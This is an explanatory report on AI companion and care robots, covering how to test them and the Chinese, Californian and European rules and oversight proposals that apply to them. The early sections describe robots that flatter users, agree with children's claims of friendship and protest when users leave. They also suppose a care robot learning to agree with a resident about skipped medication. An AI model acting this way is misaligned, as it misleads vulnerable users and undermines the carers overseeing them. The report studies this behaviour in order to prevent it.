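Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. This can make models sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear. Common Sense Media describes AI companions for children as "always-agreeable" and worries that real relationships will seem difficult by comparison. When testers posing as children told AI toys "I think you're my best friend", the toys agreed, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026).

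A robot can agree with users without deferring to them. In Murray and colleagues' study, the robot Miko 3 sometimes resisted when researchers said they were leaving, and once replied that it would feel very sad. Accepting a child's friendship and protesting when she leaves both keep her talking.

Value adaptation adds feedback from one person. The resident sighs and tells the robot to be quiet when it questions her decision to skip her tablet, and thanks it when it agrees. A robot that favours whatever has pleased her will learn to agree, although nobody designed it to and she never asked it to. Her profile will show that she values independence highly, so the change will look like successful adaptation.

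It is hard to tell from a single reply whether a robot respects a user's considered choice or is merely pleasing her, because it may use the same words in both cases. The difference appears when she is wrong about a fact, since her values can justify a different response to a risk but can't change what has happened. If she says she has taken her tablet but the dispenser is still full, a robot that has learned her values should gently tell her that it is full. One that has learned to please her will say she is probably right.

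Designers can prevent a robot from changing its safeguards on its own as it learns from a user. The user's reactions could change the robot's voice, timing and choice of topics, but a person would have to approve any change to when it calls for help. This would protect the call but not fully protect the conversation around it, because the same model might learn to reassure the user that the nurse always worries too much. Engineers would have to test what the robot says as well as what it does.

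### What a convincing test would measure

Such a test would have to last for months, with the robot's memory intact. Researchers could have each resident make the same request on the first day, at the end of an hour's conversation and after three months of use. They could also randomly choose half the robots to stop learning after the first week. If the robots that kept learning gave in more often, adaptation would be the likely cause.

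The participants would have to resemble the people who will live with the robot. The ten people who rated the quality of interaction with Liu and colleagues' robot were aged 20 to 30. Qiu and colleagues found that researchers often use healthy or non-disabled volunteers, and that some designers of dementia robots test them on invented personas or leave out people with dementia altogether. Such stand-ins speak more clearly and correct the robot more readily. Hinduja recounts that when researchers at the University of Cambridge watched 14 young children play with an AI toy, a three-year-old said "I'm sad". The toy misheard, answered that it was a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. An adult tester reading from a script would probably not have exposed that fault.

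The main outcome should be whether the robot called for help when somebody needed it:

- missed calls = occasions when help was needed and the robot did not call ÷ all occasions when help was needed
- needless calls = calls when no help was needed ÷ all calls

Researchers need to measure both how often a robot misses emergencies and how often it raises false alarms, because a robot that called a nurse every ten minutes would never miss an emergency but would raise many false alarms. They also need a record that doesn't come from the robot, such as a dispenser log or a nurse's notes.

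How much people use a robot is a poor measure of its success. Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, look back on a medication-reminder system that seven people with mild cognitive impairment and their care partners used for 20 weeks. About 38% of all interactions came from misunderstandings, as users repeated themselves, rephrased or asked why the reminder had come. A count of interactions would have recorded this frustration as engagement. The system predates language models, but usage is also hard to interpret in its successor, which checks in with people twice a day. Someone who doesn't reply may have heard all she wanted to know, or may have missed the message.

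The test would also need many trials. Liu and colleagues' robot responded correctly all ten times to a complaint of leg pain, but a robot that fails a quarter of the time would still get all ten right in about one of every 18 such tests. If a robot never fails in *n* independent trials, researchers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that it misses fewer than one call in a hundred, they would need about 300 trials without a miss.

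Nobody could test a robot's safeguards by letting 300 residents go without heart drugs. Researchers could stage most of the missed doses with a harmless tablet, and have a nurse watch the real ones and act whatever the robot did. They would still have to repeat the test after major updates, because companies change the language models that the robots run on. Few buyers could ask for such results today. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots in general. Until someone publishes such figures for a care robot, a care home should treat the robot's conversation as one way of noticing trouble, and keep an alarm that works without it.

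## Who should oversee these robots: laws, standards and proposals for care settings

A care home manager can switch off a robot that upsets residents, but cannot inspect its language model or make its manufacturer publish test results. Only governments can require this of companies, and most have written their rules for chatbots, toys, machines or medical devices rather than for care robots. By December 2026 China had detailed rules on emotional companions, California had voted to take chatbot toys off the market for four years, and the European Union had several laws that each covered part of a companion robot.

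### China's rules on emotional companions

China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction (full text translated into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026). They exclude customer service, teaching, office assistants and similar tools that involve no such interaction.

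Under China's rules for AI companion services, a provider may not aim to replace users' social contacts, control their minds or make them dependent. It must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and repeat this prominently to anyone who seems dependent. It must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links this reminder to dependent users, but the text of the rules applies it to everyone. When someone wants to stop, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation, which would rule out a robot that protests when a child says goodbye.

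The duties to users in distress settle part of the dispute about overriding users. If someone shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If someone is clearly about to harm themselves, or faces a heavy financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. For example, a resident who told her robot that she wanted to die could not stop the provider from calling her daughter. It is less clear whether the provider would have to call if she refused a heart tablet, because the text's examples of danger to life are self-harm and suicide.

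China's rules on AI companions give children much more specific protection than older people. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual relative or partner, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other companions to children under 14. They must also provide a mode for minors that has time limits and lets guardians receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block characters and limit spending. For older users, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently and respond to requests for help. An earlier draft would have banned services that simulate older users' relatives, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but the final text doesn't. A companion could therefore play the granddaughter of an 85-year-old user, as the South Korean doll Hyodol does.

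Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), two Chinese legal scholars, criticise the measures for identifying vulnerable people by age alone, and want to add mental condition as a criterion. The special protections currently cover a mentally sharp 80-year-old but not a 55-year-old with early dementia.

The measures do not mention robots, but they cover emotional company delivered by audio, so a talking robot that provides it very probably falls under them. PARO probably does not, because it imitates a seal rather than a person. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, advise companies to check a product's emotional interaction, virtual identity and physical body separately, since several sets of rules can apply at once. They think no single set fully covers an elder-care companion robot with a lifelike face. China's 2026 standards system for humanoid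 robots deals with physical safety, and separate rules may require experts to review the ethics of a companion robot because it affects people's emotions. 段, 王 and colleagues consider it still unsettled who is liable when a robot's own decision causes harm, and which care decisions a person must make.

A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined only up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to twice that if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order it to stop the service, which matters more to a large company. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued companion features in their main chatbots on the day the measures took effect. Operators of other apps then reported an influx of users, some of whom had evidently switched companions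 rather than giving them up. These operators began checking identity documents.

### California's pause on chatbot toys

California's governor signed Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make, sell or offer to retailers a toy that includes a companion chatbot. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. The law exempts three kinds of product:

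- bots used only for customer service, research or similar business purposes;
- video-game bots that discuss only the game;
- stand-alone voice assistants that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses.

The age limit changed twice. A December 2025 draft from the California Senate (2025) covered toys for children aged 12 or under. By June 2026 the limit was under 18, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the final law covers toys for children under 16. The law expires on 1 January 2031. It has no stated start date, but under California's usual rule for new statutes it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In early December, Belsky (2026) still described the pause as upcoming in *When a toy becomes a friend*.

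The ban would probably make it illegal to sell a new robot like Moxie. It would not apply to ElliQ, because ElliQ is not designed or marketed for children's play. A robot that plays games with autistic children during therapy is harder to classify. The ban covers making and selling toys but not using them, so children can keep the ones they have.

California already had a law on companion chatbots, passed in 2025, that applies whether or not the chatbot has a body. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Talking robots for older people probably have to meet the first requirement too. Neither law relies on inspectors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per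 violation, whichever is greater.

Supporters of the pause argue that toy makers have moved faster than research and safety rules. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that young children often credit conversational AI with human-like knowledge and authority, and may follow its bad advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California objected to using children as a testing ground. The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1, according to a California Senate press release.

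Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, replies that a ban would prevent researchers from learning how a year of ordinary use affects a child. A ban also treats companies that give parents transcripts, delete recordings after 90 days and offer working controls the same as companies that do none of this, so neither group has a reason to improve. And children can still use chatbots on phones and tablets. In a national study that Hinduja published with Justin Patchin, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) adds that the ban would deny children technology that might help them.

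A business group also objected that the definition of a toy was too broad. Retailers wanted to be liable only if they knew a product broke the law, but the final text contains no such condition.

The argument about research is weaker than it looks, because companies can keep selling these toys in other states, and researchers could study children there. But the law doesn't assign anyone to write the missing safety standards. If nobody has written them by 2031, companies can sell the same toys in California again, with four more years of sales experience elsewhere and no new rules to meet. A better law would have named an agency to set the standards and allowed each toy back on sale once it met them. The toys' poor results in safety tests are a good reason to keep them from three-year-olds, but a much weaker reason to keep them from fifteen-year-olds who already have phones.

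### What European law covers

The European Union regulates a companion robot according to what it does and what its manufacturer says it is for. The table lists the main laws.

| Law | When it covers a companion robot | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerability | The robot exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, distorts their behaviour, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Since February 2025 |
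| AI Act, high-risk duties | The robot infers emotions from biometric data, or its AI forms part of a regulated product, such as some medical devices and toys, that needs an outside safety assessment | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Medical Device Regulation | The manufacturer intends it to treat, monitor or relieve a disease or disability | In force |
| Machinery Regulation | The robot has powered moving parts and no more specific law applies | From January 2027, replacing an older directive |
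| Toy Safety Regulation | The manufacturer designs or intends it for play by children under 14 | From August 2030, replacing an older directive |

The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies whether a robot is meant to distort someone's behaviour or merely does so, which makes it closer to the Sharkeys' account of unintended deception than to Sorell and Draper's view. But it covers only significant harm. A robot would probably break the law if it looked sad until a man with dementia spent his rent money on a subscription, but probably not if it looked equally sad until he took his heart tablet, even though the pressure on him would be much the same.

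The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is a workplace, so the ban protects a nurse whose face a robot reads, but not the resident beside her. Using emotion recognition on residents is legal but counts as high-risk, which will require risk management, automatic event logs and human oversight. Whoever uses the system must also tell residents about it. These rules do not cover a robot that infers from a resident's words alone that she is unhappy, because words are not biometric data.

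The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Existing rules require that people be told, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A resident with dementia may forget this by the next day, so a single notice may not be enough.

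Suppose a care home in Lyon buys a talking robot on wheels, sold as a companion. Machinery law covers the risk that it runs into someone, and the new machinery regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent psychological stress from sharing a space with such a machine. Data protection law covers its recordings. Toy law does not apply. Neither does medical device law, as long as the manufacturer promises only company and conversation. If the manufacturer advertised that the robot reduces agitation in people with dementia, the same robot would become a medical device and need clinical evidence, so a company can avoid a good deal of scrutiny by making no medical claims.

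That leaves much of what worries critics of these robots unaddressed. No one has to measure whether residents grow dependent on the robot, whether relatives visit less, or whether after six months it agrees with whatever a resident says. 段 and colleagues note that some members of the European Parliament want to list AI companions as high-risk. The duties on risk management and oversight would then apply even if a company made no medical claim.

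For products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, a revised European product liability directive treats software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. A resident who developed clinical depression could claim if she proved that a defect in the robot had caused it, but she could not claim just for becoming lonelier.

### A duty of care for whoever runs the companion

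Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that these gaps have a common cause. Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026) summarises Wu's article on conversational companions in mental health. In Wu's view, European law protects people's rights and regulates products, whereas companion AI causes harm through a relationship. Wu identifies three mismatches:

- between legal rights and harm that arises within a relationship;
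- between fixed categories of vulnerable people and vulnerability that emerges over time;
- between checking a product and overseeing continuing care.

A healthy widower might buy a talking robot at 70. Only his age puts him in a vulnerable group, and the robot passes every check. If his closest friend dies three years later, he might stop going out and talk to the robot for nine hours a day. He would then depend on it, even though the robot might not have changed.

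Wu distinguishes four legal types of companion AI, only one of which is a medical device. None of them puts a company in a doctor's legal position, so Wu proposes a separate "relational duty of care" that arises when a user is in serious need. Several parties would share this duty, but the application's operator would bear most of it. Courts and regulators could apply it within existing law, using it to interpret fundamental rights and the broadly worded safety requirements in product laws.

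Sharing the duty would suit care-home robots, though Wu does not write about them. A nurse can see that a resident has stopped coming to dinner but cannot change how the robot talks. The company can, but it may not know about the missed dinners. If both owed the resident a duty, the nurse would have to report the problem and the company would have to respond.

A company can respond to serious need only if it notices it, and it would notice the widower's nine hours a day only by monitoring him. A court would also have to decide when heavy use becomes serious need. A company unsure how a court would decide might refuse to serve lonely or depressed people, or close its companion service, as two Chinese companies did. Regulators could reduce this risk by stating what they expect, such as a human check when someone's use rises sharply and stays high.

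### What the technical standards add

Standards describe in more detail than laws how manufacturers can make a robot safe. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a manufacturer that follows a standard formally recognised by the EU is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014, and its committee has been working on a successor that covers service robots generally. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It deals with hazards such as collisions, unstable loads and wrong autonomous decisions, but it excludes toys and medical devices. Although it is useful for a wheeled robot that fetches water, it offers little guidance on a tabletop robot that talks to people all day but cannot collide with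 them.

BS 8611, a British guide whose second edition appeared in 2023, applies safety assessment methods to ethical risks. Designers list hazards such as deception, overdependence and loss of privacy, judge how serious each is and decide how to reduce it. Because the document is guidance, it sets no threshold that a robot must meet to pass an inspection.

Three standards from the IEEE, an international engineering association, are relevant to social robots. IEEE 7000 (2021) describes a process for addressing ethical concerns during design. IEEE 7001 (2021) defines levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for different groups, including users and accident investigators, so a buyer can request a particular level and have the robot tested for it. IEEE 7014 (2024) covers emulated empathy, meaning systems that detect or respond to people's emotions as if they understood them. Of the three, it most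 closely addresses the main selling point of companion robots.

A buyer can make a voluntary standard a condition of sale. A public programme that pays for thousands of robots could refuse any product whose manufacturer had not followed IEEE 7014, and the manufacturer would have more reason to meet that demand than the same demand from one care home. But these standards apply mainly to design, and a nurse cannot use them to judge whether a particular robot suits a particular resident.

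### Six proposals for care settings

Researchers and regulators have proposed ways to monitor what happens once people start using robots. The proposals differ in who can intervene and how early.

| Proposal | Who acts | What they can see | What they can stop | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before deployment | Company, regulator or ethics committee | Design, test results, expected users | The launch or purchase | Compulsory for emotional companions in China |
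| Renewed consent | The user, helped by staff or a proxy | How the user feels about the robot now | That person's use of it | In research trials |
| Trained staff in charge | Nurse, carer or therapist | The session as it happens | The session | In many trials |
| Event recorder and investigation | Independent investigators | What the robot sensed, decided and did | A repeat of the accident | In research, not in routine care |
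| Inspection | Care regulator | Records, staff, residents, the robot in use | The home's use of the robot | Inspection is routine, but rarely concerns robots |
| Plan for ending the service | Company and buyer | Contracts, stored data, notice periods | A sudden loss | In part, by some companies |

#### Assessment before deployment

Sharkey and Sharkey recommend legislation and an assessment framework for sensitive uses of robots. Their argument from harm requires such oversight, because someone has to estimate the harm before a robot reaches people who may not recognise it. Palmier and colleagues reviewed 25 publications on robots and related systems that coach older people. They similarly recommend testing these systems before they enter everyday settings and getting approval from an independent ethics committee.

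China provides a large-scale example of such a scheme. A provider must assess its service before launch, when new technology changes it substantially, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment report must cover how the service recognises users in extreme distress, how long people use it, how old they are, how it protects minors and older people, and how it handles complaints. Provincial officials review the reports every year and can order a new assessment or inspect the company.

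The main weakness is that the company assesses itself. An outside assessor should test both new robots and those that have spent months learning from their users. An ethics committee could do this for one hospital, but repeating the work in every care home would be wasteful. A national body could assess the product once and let each home decide whether the robot suits its residents.

#### Consent that staff ask for again

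A resident who agrees to a robot may later forget that it records her. Palmier and colleagues recommend asking for consent regularly and reminding people what the robot is and does. If someone can no longer explain what she wants, staff should watch how she behaves around the robot. A proxy can consent on her behalf, and she can write an advance directive while she still has capacity. But one of the publications they reviewed leaves the final decision on using the robot to the user herself.

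Some researchers already do this, as in the daily checks in Inoue and colleagues' PARO trial. Asking daily would be excessive for a robot kept in a woman's room, but staff could ask again when her capacity changes, when she seems uneasy, and when an update gives the robot a new ability. For example, if she accepted a robot with scripted reminders, she has not agreed to one that uses a language model to discuss her marriage.

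Consent means little if people lose something by refusing. Palmier and colleagues warn that people may have to accept a device to receive other care or benefits, and that hopes of saving money may put pressure on them. A care home could partly guard against this by guaranteeing in writing that residents who refuse the robot will get as many staff visits as before. Someone other than the manager who bought the robot should ask residents whether they want it.

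#### Trained staff in charge of sessions

A carer in the room can intervene faster than anyone else, for example by taking PARO away within seconds if its movement upsets a resident. The most consistent signs of benefit in the PARO trials also came from sessions led by trained staff, so having them lead may make the robot both safer and more useful. But Palmier and colleagues cite a finding that health professionals had no recommendations or training to help them adopt such systems, and they call for structured training and supervision, along with a clear statement that the robot supplements staff rather than replacing them.

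This works for a half-hour session with a robotic seal. It cannot work the same way for a robot that starts conversations at two in the morning, and care homes often buy such robots because they are short of staff. For a robot that is always on, a trained staff member could instead be responsible for reviewing its settings each week, asking the resident about it and switching off functions that cause trouble. The manufacturer would have to let staff switch off those functions without calling an engineer.

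#### Event recorders and investigations

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would securely record what the robot sensed, decided and did. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a scenario in which a neighbour finds an older woman collapsed on the floor while her assistance robot wanders about aimlessly. The robot should have called for help when she stopped moving. Without a record, investigators could not tell whether a sensor had failed, the software had misjudged the situation or the call had not gone through.

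Winfield and colleagues later published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots, and planned mock investigations in which volunteers would play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. These exercises can show whether a record contains what an investigator needs, but not whether a manufacturer would hand it over after a real death.

If a robot fails to report that a resident refused her heart tablet, its recorder should have kept the audio of her refusal, the speech software's transcript, the model's reply and any action that a later check blocked. Investigators could then see where the error arose. A log of the model's inputs and outputs would not fully explain why it gave a particular reply, but investigators could rerun the same inputs to see how often it made the same mistake.

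A recorder that runs constantly in a bedroom is a serious intrusion. Designers could have it overwrite its recordings every few hours, as some flight recorders do, and save the recordings only after a fall, an alarm or a complaint. But staff may discover a missed dose a day later, when the record has gone. The home could agree with each resident on how long to keep recordings, and store an encrypted copy that neither the manufacturer nor the manager could open alone.

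Investigators also need to be independent. In aviation, public bodies investigate accidents to prevent future ones, and they publish their findings for every airline to read. No comparable body appears to exist for care robots. If each manufacturer privately investigates accidents involving its robots, other care homes may learn about a fault only when one of their own residents is hurt.

#### Inspection by care regulators

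Care homes already have inspectors, but most private homes with an ElliQ do not. According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, technology in a care home has to fit aged-care regulation, clinical governance, accreditation and audit. They say that private homes rely mainly on consumer protection and general privacy and safety law, and that record-keeping varies between households.

In England, the Care Quality Commission inspects care homes against legal requirements that include dignity, consent and safe care. It can impose conditions on a home and, in the worst cases, cancel its registration. Inspectors could use these powers without waiting for a law on robots. They could ask who agreed to the robot in a resident's room, who reads its reports, what happens when the resident tells it to leave and which staff member can switch it off. They could also talk to the resident without the manager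 present, which product assessments don't allow.

A care inspector cannot order the manufacturer to change a robot's software, and may visit a home only once in several years. The care regulator would need to report faults to whichever authority oversees the product. If inspectors in ten homes heard that the same model of robot had contradicted residents about their medicine, the product authority could order a correction for every home. The care regulator could deal with the homes that had ignored complaints.

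For people in private homes, the body that pays for the robot could do part of the oversight. A Medicaid programme, for example, could have someone telephone users twice a year to ask about the robot, rather than asking through the robot itself, and could stop buying from a company that does not correct problems. It could not inspect a private home as it would a care home, and this approach would leave out people who buy their own robots.

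#### Plans for ending a service

Every robot service will eventually end, perhaps as abruptly as Moxie's. China's measures require providers to give notice before they stop a service, or to announce it promptly if advance notice is impossible. A company that collapses overnight could use this exception, although its users need the warning most. The measures also let users copy their conversation records, so a family could keep a child's conversations with a companion.

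Sixth Tone reports that in the first closures under the measures, Alibaba shut down its companion feature at once, while ByteDance gave users three months to move their data to a sister app before deleting it on 15 October. ByteDance's approach is kinder, but it also steers attached users towards another of its products.

A care home can negotiate better terms in its contract before it buys the robot. The company could promise six months' notice before it ends the service, a basic mode that works without its servers, and a copy of each resident's settings in a form that another system can read. The home would still need its own plan, because a contract with a bankrupt company may be worthless. Staff should know which alarms and reminders depend on the robot, how to replace them the same evening if it stops working, and which residents would miss it. If a resident says goodnight to the robot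 every day, a carer could start visiting her at that hour some weeks before the home removes the robot, and keep visiting afterwards.
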